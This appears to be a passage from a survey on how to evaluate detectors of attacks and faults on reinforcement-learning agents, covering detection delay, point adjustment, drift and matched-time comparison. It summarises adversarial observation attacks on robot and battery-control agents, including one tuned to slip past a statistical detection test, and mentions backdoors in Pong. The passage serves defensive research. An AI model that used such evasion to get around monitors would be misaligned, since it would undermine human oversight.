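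The results are less suitable for judging whole episodes. In an additional test with a newer backdoor attack on Pong, PolicyGuard had a recall of 75% and a false-positive rate of 10% per step. If the steps were independent, the any-alarm rule would catch 99.6% of attacks within four steps, but it would also raise an alarm in about two-thirds of clean ten-step stretches and practically every clean 200-step episode. Requiring alarms on four consecutive steps would reduce false alarms to at most 2% of clean 200-step episodes, but would catch only 32% of attacks within the first four steps.

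### Detection delay, missed attacks and repeated alarms

*Detection delay* is the number of steps from the start of an attack to the next alarm. The average delay depends on how a study treats runs without an alarm, runs with an alarm before the attack, and repeated alarms.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Saberi Khomami and Vassileva, 2026) reports all of these separately, though it studies a change of task rather than an attack. One agent sees the colour of a target and sends a message to a second agent, which has to move there. The task changes halfway through 40,000 training episodes, and a detector has to notice the change from the agents' returns, with time measured in episodes.

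Their own detector, PPR, smooths the returns over eight episodes, measures how much the smoothed curve fluctuates, and tests whether recent fluctuations differ from earlier ones. They compare it with the same statistical test applied directly to the smoothed or the raw returns. The table shows averages over three runs in which the reward rule changed:

| Detector input | Delay (episodes) | Alarms before the change | Repeated alarms after the first correct one |
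|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | 251 | 10.7 | 11.0 |
| Smoothed returns | 104 | 298.3 | 286.3 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 (one run of three) | 0 | 0 |

The detector with smoothed returns had the shortest delay, 104 episodes, but this may be due to chance. It raised 298 false alarms in the first 20,000 episodes, or about one every 67 episodes. If false alarms came at random at that rate, the first one after the change would come after 67 episodes on average, sooner than the measured delay. The detector also raised alarms about as often after the change as before it. PPR raised a false alarm only about once in 1,900 episodes, so its delay of 251 episodes is much better evidence that it detected the change. Some of the early alarms counted as false may reflect real changes in the returns, since the agents were still learning.

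A run without an alarm has no detection delay to average. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva average the delay over detected runs only and state how many runs that includes. Without that number, the average could favour a detector that misses most attacks. Suppose detector A catches one of ten attacks after five steps and misses the rest, while detector B catches all ten after 20 steps each. The average delay over detected runs is 5 steps for A and 20 for B. If each attack lasts 400 steps and a miss counts as a delay of 400, A's average rises to 360.5 and B's stays at 20. Reporting the share of attacks caught within, say, 10, 50 and 100 steps avoids having to choose a delay for misses.

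An alarm before the attack is a false alarm, and it can also make the measured detection delay meaningless. If the first alarm stops the robot, the attack never takes place, and if the alarm stays on until the attack begins, the detector appears to respond instantly. Researchers therefore have to state whether they reset the detector, exclude the run, or count it as a failure.

Repeated alarms matter mainly when a person has to respond to them. Several alarms during one attack may need only one response, but separate false alarms in clean runs could each interrupt work. If a study merges successive alarms into one event, it should do so in both clean and attacked runs.

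### How episode length can pass for detection

Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, study alarms that warn when a robot arm is about to fail a task. The failures are not caused by attacks, but many attack detectors use the same alarm rule. A monitor scores the robot's behaviour throughout the episode and raises an alarm when the highest score so far exceeds a threshold. An alarm counts as false only if the episode succeeds.

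In Jadhav and colleagues' simulations, successful episodes end when the robot completes the task, while failed ones continue to the time limit. Elapsed time alone can therefore identify failures. In one group of tasks, a detector that used only elapsed time would flag 100% of failures and only 10.1% of successes. To prevent this, they compare scores only up to the length of the shortest recorded episode of the same task. This lowers the time-only detector's AUROC to 0.500, which is chance.

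Attacks can also shorten episodes. An attacked walker may fall after 200 steps, while a clean one continues for 1,000. The clean run then has five times as many chances to produce a high maximum score, which makes a good detector look worse. If a score falls over time, as AD³'s divergence does while the action pattern settles, attacked runs may end with high scores because they are short. Comparing runs over the same number of steps removes both effects but misses attacks that start after that point.

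Jadhav and colleagues also report how many alarms come early. On ten long tasks, their monitor flagged 48% of failing episodes in less time than the shortest successful episode took, compared with 39% for a monitor that did not keep learning after deployment. They point out that such an alarm may still come after the failure has become unavoidable.

When an alarm stops the robot, researchers cannot tell whether the episode would have succeeded or, if the robot was under attack, whether the attack would have done harm. In simulation, they can avoid this problem by recording the alarm and letting the episode continue, but doing so on a real robot may be too dangerous.

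### The dispute over point adjustment

*Point adjustment* mixes the two units, and researchers who look for anomalies in sensor records have argued about it for years. If a detector raises a single alarm anywhere in an anomalous segment, this method counts every step of the segment as flagged. The idea is that one alert during an incident is enough for an operator to act.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, showed that random scores can do very well under this rule. Suppose a record of 10,000 steps contains one anomaly of 500 steps, and a useless detector flags 1% of all steps at random. It hits the anomaly at least once with a probability of 99.3%, by the same formula as for false alarms in an episode. Point adjustment then credits it with all 500 steps, while its false alarms still count one by one:

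| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous steps credited (average) | 5 of 500 | 497 of 500 |
| False alarms (average) | 95 | 95 |
| Precision | 0.05 | 0.84 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.91 |

Kim and colleagues found the same effect in real data. One of their datasets comes from a small water treatment plant that researchers had attacked 41 times. On it, random scores reached an adjusted F1 of 0.969, while the best of seven published detectors reached 0.935. Without adjustment, random scores fell to 0.216 and the best detector to 0.81. The ranking of detectors with adjustment was almost unrelated to their ranking without it.

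The effect is weaker for short anomalies. In a dataset of server records, where anomalies last 90 steps on average, random scores reached 0.804 and several published detectors did better.

The argument for adjustment has some merit, because an attack may last 500 steps but leave visible traces in only some of them, so ordinary step-level recall can be too harsh. Kim and colleagues propose a compromise that credits the whole segment only if the detector flags more than K% of it. Researchers can choose K from prior knowledge, for instance setting it higher if the labels are reliable. For a result that does not depend on K, Kim and colleagues recommend the area under the curve of F1 as K rises from 0 to 100. On the water treatment data, this area was 0.88 for a trained detector and 0.41 for random scores.

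Other proposals count incidents or limit how late the first alarm may come:

- **One incident, one count.** *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) includes a version in which a segment counts once, whatever its length. In one of its examples, a long detected anomaly and two false alarms give an adjusted precision of 0.8. If each counts once, precision is one in three.
- **A composite F-score.** *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) recommends this measure when one warning per anomaly is enough. It combines the share of anomalies detected with the precision per step. For the random detector above, it is about 0.1.
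- **A time limit.** The detector gets credit only if it raises an alarm within the first k steps. With a limit of ten steps, the random detector's chance of a hit falls from 99.3% to 9.6%.
- **Decreasing credit.** *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) proposes a version of point adjustment designed to reward quick detection.

Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested whether random detectors could still do well under the newer metrics, using 250 records with one anomaly each. A single random attempt came within 10% of the best real detector's score on at most 11% of the records. When Lyu reported only the best of 41 random attempts, it came that close on 60% of the records by AUROC, but on only 8% by the area under the precision–recall curve.

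AUROC can be high by chance because the steps of one anomaly are not independent evidence. A random score that drifts slowly may happen to be high during the anomaly, which ranks all its steps near the top. The same problem arises when an attack on a control agent runs in one unbroken block. Five hundred attacked steps in one episode provide little more evidence than a single attack, so a study needs many attacked episodes and should report all its random seeds.

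### Matching the unit to the response

Point adjustment goes wrong because it counts hits by incident and false alarms by step. A study can use either unit if it applies it to both, and the better choice depends on what follows an alarm:

| Response to an alarm | Unit | Most useful figures |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one observation or action | Step | True-positive and false-positive rates per step |
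| Switch to a backup controller for a few seconds | Window | Unnecessary switches per hour, detection delay |
| Stop the robot or forfeit the game | Episode | Share of clean runs stopped, share of attacked runs stopped before harm occurs |
| Examine the records afterwards | Episode | True-positive and false-positive rates per episode |

If the defence replaces suspicious readings with estimates, as in the work of Xiong and colleagues, the detector must judge each step separately. A detector that catches one attacked step in ten would leave the agent acting on the other nine false readings, even though it might detect 99.5% of attacked episodes. A false-positive rate of 1% may be acceptable, since the defence would replace only about ten true readings in a 1,000-step run. Guo and Huang suggest a similar response for backdoors, in which the agent takes a safe default action.

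If each alarm stops the robot, a false alarm rate of 1% per step could interrupt nearly every clean run. Missing most of the attacked steps matters less if the first alarm comes in time. The detection delay plus the time needed to stop must be shorter than the time the attack takes to do harm. PolicyGuard's test on the first four steps suits an agent that fails after seven steps. AD³'s delay of about 600 steps in Pong may be acceptable in a long game or for an investigation afterwards, but the same number of steps would leave the simulated walker under attack for almost five seconds.

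## Clean comparison runs and drift within an episode

To calculate an AUROC or a false-positive rate, researchers need clean steps to compare with the attacked ones. These can come from the same episode before the attack, from other clean episodes, or from a second run of the same episode without the attack. The choice matters because many detectors give higher scores late in an episode than early, even without an attack. If the attacked steps also come late, this *drift* can be mistaken for detection of the attack.

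### Three sources of clean steps

The simplest source of clean steps for comparison is the same episode, before the anomaly begins. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, a fault starts at a random step and lasts until the episode ends. The study labels the steps before the fault as clean and the rest as anomalous, calculates an AUROC for each episode and averages the results. Nasvytis and colleagues label their steps in the same way.

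A useless detector that outputs only the current step number would get an AUROC of 1.0 in every episode of such a test, wherever the fault starts, because every anomalous step comes after every clean one. Random starting points help only if researchers pool the steps of many episodes before calculating the AUROC. Even then, the step counter reaches 0.83 if the starting points are spread evenly across the episode.

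Comparing attacked steps with the same steps of clean episodes lowers the counter's score to 0.5. But clean episodes differ from one another at the same step, and these differences can hide the effect of a weak attack. At step 300, for example, the walker may be landing on one foot in one run and pushing off in another.

A *matched-time comparison* avoids most of this variation. Researchers run the simulator twice from the same random seed, once with the disturbance and once without. The two runs are identical until the disturbance begins, and researchers compare only the steps after that point. Mittag and colleagues use this as the main measure in OOD-RL-Bench, their test framework for anomaly detectors. If a fault starts at step 166 of 500, the 334 later scores are the positive cases, and the scores from the same steps of the clean run are the negative ones. The step counter gets an AUROC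 of 0.5 because it gives both runs the same scores.

The matched-time comparison prevents drift from being mistaken for detection, but drift can still hide a real effect. The AUROC compares every disturbed step with every clean step, so it also compares disturbed step 200 with clean step 450. Suppose the clean score rises by 0.01 per step and a fault adds 0.5. The disturbed score is then higher than the clean score at every step, but the AUROC is only 0.64. Correcting for drift can therefore still improve a detector's result.

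### Why clean scores drift

Many detectors use a model's prediction error as their score, and some phases of a task are harder to predict than others. For example, a lander moves smoothly in free fall, but its speed and tilt change abruptly when a leg touches the ground. This contact happens late in the episode, so the errors tend to rise towards the end.

The way a detector combines scores can add to the drift. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), a study of alarms for robots about to fail a task, found that its scores varied considerably within a run and were often lowest at the start. Its detector adds up the scores in a window of recent steps, and at the start the window is almost empty. With a window of 20 decisions and a constant score of 1 per decision, the sum rises from 1 to 20 as the window fills.

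Tests on other time series have a similar problem. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020) found that many anomalies in a widely used Yahoo dataset lie near the end of the record, so a method that flags the last point has a good chance of being right. *Online Model-based Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2024) suggests that this bias may be unavoidable, because systems usually run normally and then fail.

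That argument is weaker for attacks, since an attacker can start at the first step or stop halfway through. Tests can include such cases. Lin and colleagues, for example, attacked in blocks, and their detector's score fell again between attacks, which a steady upward drift could not have caused.

### Disturbing a recording or a live run

Researchers can alter the stored observations from a clean run, or alter observations while the agent is acting. In a recording, the agent has already chosen its actions from the true observations, so changing a walking robot's recorded knee angle leaves the torques the same and the robot keeps walking. In a live run, the false angle changes the torques, and the robot may soon reach states it would not otherwise have visited.

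Adding a disturbance to a recorded episode tests how detectable the disturbance itself is, while a live run also includes its effects on the rest of the episode. Recordings are convenient because every detector receives the same data and the original recording serves as the clean comparison. Recordings are unsuitable for testing faults in the motors or the physics, because changing a recorded action does not change where the robot went.

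Testing on a disturbed recording can make a detector of observation attacks look worse or better than it is. AD³ analyses only the agent's actions, which stay the same in a disturbed recording, so its matched-time AUROC would be exactly 0.5. Another detector might check whether the policy would have chosen the recorded action after the recorded observation. This check would work well on a disturbed recording, because the agent acted on the original observation. In a real attack, the agent acts on the false observation, so the check would not detect it.

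*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* injects even its sensor faults while the agent is running, so they affect the agent's behaviour. Shutting down some of the lander's sensors, for example, cut its average return from 213.5 to 124.4. The study altered at most 20% of the sensors and avoided faults that made the agent fail almost at once, because a crash is trivial to detect.

Live clean and disturbed runs from the same seed diverge once the disturbance begins. By step 300, the disturbed walker may be lying on the ground while the clean one is still walking. In a comparison at matched time steps, detecting the fall then counts in the detector's favor, even if an alarm at that point is too late. Reporting the AUROC separately for the first 10 or 50 steps after onset would show whether the detector responds to the disturbance before its consequences appear.

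### Eight detectors on the lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues demonstrated OOD-RL-Bench with a single trained DQN agent that lands reliably, with an average return of about 230. They fitted eight detectors to 30 clean episodes and tested them on nine disturbances, with 20 episodes for each. Every disturbance began at step 166 of 500. The table gives averages over the nine disturbances, except for the column on clean runs:

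| Detector | What raises its score | Matched-time AUROC | AUROC on clean runs with invented labels | Mean delay (maximum 334 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Next state far from the predictions of several models | 0.874 | 0.675 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual statistics over recent observations | 0.839 | 0.642 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | Observation rare in clean data | 0.730 | 0.376 | 163.1 |
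| Ensemble disagreement | Models disagree about the next state | 0.720 | 0.669 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Observation hard to reconstruct | 0.705 | 0.457 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Observation far from the clean average | 0.649 | 0.661 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Similar runs move apart unusually fast | 0.539 | 0.812 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | Deviations build up over time | 0.495 | 0.637 | 145.5 |

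Drift accounts for most of the Lyapunov detector's apparent success. When Mittag and colleagues compared late steps with early steps of the same episodes, the detector's average AUROC was 0.901, close to the 0.935 of the probabilistic ensemble dynamics model (PEDM). When they compared steps at matched times instead, PEDM's average fell to 0.874 and the Lyapunov detector's fell to 0.539, barely better than chance.

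Their clean-run control confirms this. They labelled the steps from 166 onwards as anomalous in episodes without any disturbance, then calculated the AUROC. A detector whose scores don't drift should have an AUROC of about 0.5, but the Lyapunov detector reached 0.812 and five others were between 0.63 and 0.68. The kernel density detector had an AUROC of 0.376 because its scores tend to fall during a clean episode, so a comparison within episodes would make it look worse than it is.

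It is tempting to correct for drift by subtraction:

adjusted AUROC = AUROC within episodes − AUROC on clean runs + 0.5

Mittag and colleagues report this value only as a diagnostic. A detector that separated disturbed from clean steps perfectly (the maximum AUROC of 1) but drifted as much as PEDM would get only 1 − 0.675 + 0.5 = 0.825. For PEDM's averages, the formula gives 0.76, well below the matched-time result.

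The results for each disturbance show how much an average over all nine conceals:

| Disturbance | Applied to | Best detector by AUROC | Its AUROC | Its mean delay | Shortest mean delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings randomly set to zero | Recording | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
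| Sudden shift of all readings | Recording | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Delayed observations | Recording | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Stuck engine command | Live run | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Movements scaled up | Live run | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Movements scaled up when the main engine fires | Live run | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |
| Movements gradually scaled up | Live run | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |

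Delayed observations are hard to detect because each one is a genuine observation from up to ten steps earlier and looks normal by itself. The kernel density detector ignores actions, so it cannot detect that a stuck engine is not following the agent's commands. It still scores well on this fault in a live run because the lander soon ends up in unusual states, which it can detect.

PEDM ranks first by AUROC but takes an average of 271.9 of the 334 possible steps to raise an alarm, with episodes without an alarm counted as 334 steps. It never raised an alarm for the fault tied to the main engine. Its threshold is the highest score in the held-out clean data, so a disturbed step can score higher than its clean counterpart and still stay below the threshold.

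The detector using time-series features was the fastest, taking 49.2 steps on average, but some of its speed is probably due to false alarms. It was also the fastest at detecting delayed observations, at 72.6 steps, yet its AUROC there was only 0.533. Since it could barely tell disturbed steps from clean ones, the disturbance probably did not cause most of those alarms.

### Choosing the strength of a disturbance

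The strength of a disturbance can matter as much as the choice of detector. Mittag and colleagues tested a fault that scales up the lander's movements. When they raised the scaling from 1.15 to 2.2 times normal size, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 to 0.927, the figure in the main results. Researchers who choose the strength after seeing such scores can make a detector look good or maximize its lead over other detectors.

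Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) designed a follow-up, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, to prevent this. They fixed all strengths before running any detector and used six tasks: the lunar lander, the two-part swinging arm, three MuJoCo robots and a simplified version of Breakout. For each combination of task and disturbance, they measured the physical effect at many strengths, for example how far the observations moved from those of the clean run. They then chose five strengths that produced about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest achievable effect.

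Of the 54 combinations, 15 failed this procedure:

- **Six were numerically unstable** at high strengths.
- **Four had a weaker effect at higher strengths.** All were delayed observations.
- **Three had fewer than five distinct levels of effect.**
- **Two depended on an action that was too rare or too common.** The disturbance has to be active in 20% to 80% of clean steps.

Only four disturbances passed in all six tasks: random noise, readings set to zero, a sudden shift and a stuck actuator. The main results use only these four. Mittag and colleagues had planned to require six disturbances, but lowered the number after the screening and before testing any detector.

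This procedure cannot be used to favour a particular detector deliberately, but it makes the test easier. The two disturbances that were hardest to detect on the lander, delayed observations and the fault tied to one action, each failed in four of the six tasks and are missing from the main results. Where delayed observations passed, the new detector in this study had an AUROC of about 0.68, compared with 0.958 in the main results.

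### A gain of 0.09 that shrank to 0.010

The new detector, ACTI, uses two models. One predicts the next state from the current state and action, and the other predicts the current state from the next state and the action. At each step t, ACTI calculates how likely each model considers the observed change, and takes the difference i(t) between the two log-likelihoods. It then measures how unusual this difference is for that point in the episode:

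z(t) = |i(t) − μ(t)| / σ(t)

Here μ(t) and σ(t) are the mean and standard deviation of i(t) at step t across 20 separate clean episodes, so ACTI has a built-in correction for drift. The detector score is the average of z over the last 20 steps.

Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors, training ten policies for each task so that the results would not depend on a single agent. ACTI had the highest average matched-time AUROC, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.630 for the Lyapunov detector. Its lead over PEDM was largest at the weakest disturbance level (0.923 to 0.827) and small at the strongest levels, so a study that tested only strong disturbances would have found the two almost equal.

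They also measured how much ACTI gains from using the agent's actions by comparing it with a version that receives only states. In a pilot with a single policy and comparisons within episodes, the gain appeared to be 0.09 AUROC. With matched-time comparison and ten policies per task, it was 0.010. The smaller gain was still statistically significant, but it is hardly a reason to choose one detector over another. Because the comparison method and the number of policies changed together, the study does not show how much each contributed to the reduction.

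The clean-run control suggests that drift favoured ACTI in the pilot. On clean runs with invented labels, eight of the 15 detectors showed a statistically significant separation between the "anomalous" steps and the others. ACTI was one of the eight, despite its built-in correction, but the version without actions was not.

Matched-time comparison could remove real signals along with the drift. To check this, Mittag and colleagues repeatedly swapped the labels of disturbed and clean runs in blocks of 25 steps to see how high the AUROC can get by chance. All 15 detectors did significantly better than chance. Runs with zero-strength disturbances also matched the clean runs exactly, as they must if the two simulations share the same random numbers.

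A further control undermined the idea behind ACTI by showing that the backward model did not cause its success. A version with only the forward model, but the same drift correction and averaging, had practically the same AUROC and raised alarms about two steps sooner, so Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Averaging over 20 steps instead of using single scores added 0.040 to the AUROC, four times as much as knowing the actions.

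The delays in this study need a similar control. PEDM took 12.5 steps on average to raise an alarm and ACTI took 11.1, far less than PEDM's 271.9 steps in the first study. The disturbances and tasks differ between the studies, but so does the threshold, which is here the 95th percentile of clean scores instead of the maximum. At that threshold, about one clean step in 20 raises an alarm. If false alarms were independent, a detector that did not respond to the disturbance would still raise its first alarm after about 20 steps on average. False alarms usually come in clusters, which makes the wait longer, but a delay of 11 or 12 steps is still less impressive than it seems. The clean runs from the same seeds could be used to measure the average time from the same starting step to the first false alarm.

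### From faults to attacks

Both studies inject faults rather than optimised attacks, so their rankings of detectors are weak evidence of which one would catch an attacker. Time-series features detect random noise almost perfectly because noise changes the statistics of the readings. An optimised attack can change the agent's actions with a much smaller perturbation, which need not look like noise.

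The findings about drift do apply to other attacks, because drift is a property of the clean scores and does not depend on the attack. A detector that scores 0.812 on clean runs with invented labels will look good against any attack that starts late and lasts until the end. Matched-time comparison also works for attacks that begin at the first step, which leave no clean steps for a comparison within the episode.

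Fixing the strength in advance is equally useful for attacks, but strength has to be measured differently. The distance between true and false observations suits faults, but an optimised attack can do great harm while barely changing the observations. Nasvytis and colleagues instead choose three noise levels that reduce the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. They retrain the agent at each level before measuring the loss, which lets it adapt to the noise. A study of attacks should measure the loss without retraining, because an attacked agent has not adapted.

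Attack studies also have more reason to use live runs. OOD-RL-Bench applies its sensor disturbances to recordings, which is enough to test whether a faulty reading looks unusual. Researchers can also compute an attack on a recorded observation and check whether it would have changed the agent's action. But they cannot tell from a recording whether the changed actions would have led to a crash, or whether the detector would have raised an alarm before it.

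### When there is no second run

Researchers can do a live clean run from the same seed only in simulation. Nobody can restart a real robot with exactly the same sensor noise, friction and air currents, so researchers have to compare its scores with those of other clean runs.

One way to do this is a threshold that changes during the episode. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) and *SAFE* (2025) use such thresholds to detect task failures, with experiments on real robots. Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, do the same and point out that a fixed threshold ignores the way scores naturally change over a run. *Foresight* (2026) gives the formula:

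threshold(t) = μ(t) + q · σ(t)

Researchers compute the mean μ(t) and the typical deviation σ(t) from successful runs. They then take the largest value of (score − μ(t))/σ(t) in each of these runs and choose q so that only a small share α of these maximums exceeds it. If new clean runs resemble the old ones, about the same share of them will raise at least one false alarm.

Suppose the clean score averages 1 at step 50 and 3 at step 450, with a typical deviation of 0.2 at both steps. With q = 2.5, the threshold is 1.5 at step 50 and 3.5 at step 450. A fixed threshold would have to be 3.5 throughout to avoid false alarms late in the episode, so it would miss an attack that tripled the score to 3 at step 50. In the ACTI study, correcting for the normal score at each step shortened the average delay by 16 steps and raised the AUROC by 0.009, compared with using one correction for the whole episode.

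Setting these thresholds requires many clean runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* uses 50 runs for each simulated task but only ten for each task on a real robot. Ten runs cannot guarantee a per-run false-alarm rate below 1/11, or about 9%. The study averages its results over target rates from 1% to 10%, most of which are lower than ten runs can guarantee.

The same step number can also fall at different points in a robot's task. If one run takes longer to grasp an object, step 300 may fall during the grasp in that run and after it in another. The clean scores at step 300 then vary widely, so the threshold has to be high and weak attacks go undetected. Aligning runs by phase, such as "before the grasp" and "after the grasp", would reduce this variation. However, an attack can itself delay the grasp, so the alignment could remove part of the evidence.

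The control with invented labels still works on a real robot because it needs only clean runs. Researchers can pick one clean run, pretend that an attack began at some step, and compare its later scores with those of another clean run at the same steps. Repeating this for many pairs shows how far the AUROC can differ from 0.5 by chance. If pairs of clean runs produce values from 0.35 to 0.65, an AUROC of 0.6 for a single attacked run is not evidence of detection.

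## How the attacked agent changes the result

A detector can do well on one agent and badly on another, even if the task, the attack and the false-positive rate are the same. Its detection rate depends on how easily an attacker can fool the agent, how regularly the agent behaves when it isn't under attack, and how long the agent survives when it is. It also depends on whether the agent's actions are discrete or continuous, and whether the detector reads the agent's network.

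### Regular behaviour and survival

Regular behaviour makes attacks easier to detect because it allows a lower threshold. Suppose an attack adds 2 points to the detector scores of two walking robots, one with a steady gait and one with an irregular gait. Their clean scores have standard deviations of 0.5 and 1, respectively. If the scores follow a bell curve, a false-positive rate of 1% requires a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average clean score. That is 1.2 points above the average for the steady robot and 2.3 points above it for the irregular one. The detector catches 95% of attacked steps on the steady robot, but only 37% on the irregular one.

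An agent that survives longer gives the detector more chances to raise an alarm. If a detector has an independent 2% chance of raising an alarm at each attacked step, it catches 64% of attacks on a robot that falls after 50 steps, and practically all attacks on one that stays up for 500. A fall can also help a detector, because a robot on the ground produces unusual readings. AD³ performs worse when episodes are short, and its results in Breakout were much better for one agent than for another.

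### Ten agents and one detector design

In 2022, Xiong and colleagues tested one detector design on ten agents and listed the results for each agent separately. The detector is a recurrent autoencoder, a reconstruction network with a memory of earlier observations. It learns from clean runs of the agent it will protect, so each agent has its own version.

The agents control five simulated MuJoCo robots, with between 11 and 376 readings per observation. For each robot there is a TD3 agent, which always gives the same torques for the same observation, and a PPO agent, which varies its torques at random around a preferred value. Xiong and colleagues used four attacks:

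- The opposite attack moves the torques as far as possible from the agent's original choice.
- The Q-function attack looks for the false observation that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value.
- The optimal attack uses a second agent, which has learned to choose perturbations that lower the return.
- The enchanting attack plans a harmful series of actions and computes false observations that make the agent carry them out.

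Returns in the table below are percentages of each agent's clean return without the defence. The last two columns are averages over the four attacks.

| Agent | F1, lowest to highest | Highest miss rate | False alarms in clean runs | Return: no attack, defence on | Return: attack, no defence | Return: attack, defence on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, TD3 | 0.82–0.99 | 7% | 1% | 97% | 22% | 81% |
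| Hopper, PPO | 0.94–0.97 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 11% | 94% |
| Walker2D, TD3 | 0.99 | 2% | 1% | 100% | 12% | 93% |
| Walker2D, PPO | 0.93–0.99 | 5% | 5% | 99% | 33% | 60% |
| HalfCheetah, TD3 | 0.96–0.99 | 0% | 5% | 91% | 16% | 88% |
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 0.96–0.99 | 2% | 1% | 95% | 12% | 58% |
| Ant, TD3 | 0.99 | 0% | 1% | 100% | 1% | 57% |
| Ant, PPO | 0.99 | 0% | 1% | 97% | 1% | 72% |
| Humanoid, TD3 | 0.96–1.00 | 8% | 1% | 98% | 9% | 87% |
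| Humanoid, PPO | 0.99 | 0% | 1% | 97% | 10% | 66% |

The lowest F1, 0.82 with a miss rate of 0.00, comes from the opposite attack on the hopping robot. This result is listed under TD3 in the study's table but under PPO in its text. The other miss rates are all below 4% according to the text, but the table includes values of up to 8%.

The low F1 may be due more to the timing of the attacks than to the detector. Xiong and colleagues tuned the timing to do the most harm with the fewest perturbations, but do not report the attack ratio for each agent. If the false-positive rate under attack were 1%, as in clean runs, an F1 of 0.82 with no missed attacks would mean that the attacker disturbed only about 2% of the steps. If the attacker disturbed half of the steps, the same detector would have an F1 of about 0.99. Alternatively, false alarms may become more frequent during an attack because false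 observations remain in the detector's memory.

The Q-function attack left the TD3 walker with 10% of its clean return and the PPO walker with 88%. This does not show that the PPO walker is more robust in general, because the opposite and optimal attacks harmed it slightly more than they harmed the TD3 walker. TD3 training produces the Q-function that the attack needs, whereas PPO requires training one separately, and a poor estimate would weaken the attack. The detector had 99% recall on the false observations in the Q-function attack on the PPO walker, but that attack did little harm.

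Good detection did not guarantee a good return either. Both ant detectors had an F1 of 0.99 against every attack, yet the defended ants kept only 57% and 72% of their clean return. The effect of false alarms also varied. The TD3 HalfCheetah and the PPO walker both had a false-alarm rate of 5% in clean runs, but the defence lowered the HalfCheetah's return by 9% and the walker's by only 1%.

These results can't show whether TD3 or PPO agents are easier to protect. Xiong and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the TD3 agents, so the two groups differ in more than the algorithm. There is also only one agent of each kind per robot.

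### Discrete and continuous actions

*A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) compares three agents that control a building's battery in a simulated power system. Each hour, the agent reads data such as the weather, the electricity price and the building's consumption, then decides how much to charge or discharge the battery. The discrete PPO agent chooses among 20 levels, while the continuous PPO agent and the SAC agent can choose any value.

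Changing the agent's action often did little harm. Two attacks changed about 99% of the discrete agent's actions, but raised electricity consumption only from 0.88 to 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 is the consumption without the agent. Charging the battery slightly faster or slower makes little difference. Broda-Milian and colleagues therefore designed an attack that tries to make the agent discharge the battery when it would have charged it, and vice versa. With a budget of 0.05 on readings scaled from 0 to 1, it had these effects:

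| | Discrete PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reversed by a standard attack | 4.2% | 27% |
| Decisions reversed by the new attack | 26.1% | 95.7% |
| Consumption under the new attack | 0.96 | 1.24 |

Broda-Milian and colleagues then tightened the limits on the attack to make it hard to detect. They cut the budget to 0.03 for most readings and to almost nothing for the building's consumption, and the attacker left the time and the solar generation unchanged. This attack raised consumption by 0.025 for the discrete PPO agent, 0.104 for the continuous PPO agent and 0.085 for SAC. They attribute the difference to the type of action. However, the continuous PPO agent needed 80 times as many training episodes and a different reward, so the two PPO agents differ in more than their actions.

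The attack on SAC was checked for detectability with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical test of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. For a baseline, the hours of each clean day were split at random into two sets, and this was repeated 100 times. The attacked observations differed less from the true ones than the two clean sets in any split differed from each other, so the test could not distinguish the tightly limited attack from clean data.

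This finding is weaker than it sounds. Each attacked observation is a slightly altered copy of a clean one in the comparison set, while the two baseline sets contain different hours, so the attacked set lacks the chance differences found between any two clean samples. The same test also clearly detected the attack when Broda-Milian and colleagues applied it to the size of hour-to-hour changes. Even then, 97.6% of those changes were within the clean range, so the attack was detectable over a whole simulated year but would be hard to detect in any single hour.

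The type of action therefore affects which attacks are worth testing in a detection study. An attack that passed the detection test could raise the SAC agent's consumption by nearly 10%, but the discrete agent's by only about 3%. Seriously harming the discrete agent requires larger perturbations, which are easier to detect.

### Detectors that read the agent's network

Replacing the agent can change the detector score directly if the score comes from the agent's own network. The detector by Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen takes a loss J, which measures how strongly the policy prefers its chosen action, and a small step η in a direction given by the gradient. It then compares the actual loss after this step with a straight-line forecast:

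score = J(s + η) − [J(s) + ∇J(s) · η]

The score measures how sharply the loss curves near the observation s. At clean observations it is usually well below zero, which means the loss curves downward. Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen argue that an attacker who searches for a nearby false observation tends to find one where the loss curves downward less, so the score is higher.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught at least 99.4% of fast gradient sign attacks in each of seven Atari games. Its detection rate against Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack ranged from 71% in Robotank to 99% in RoadRunner. Each game had its own agent, so these figures don't show how much of the range is due to the game and how much to the agent.

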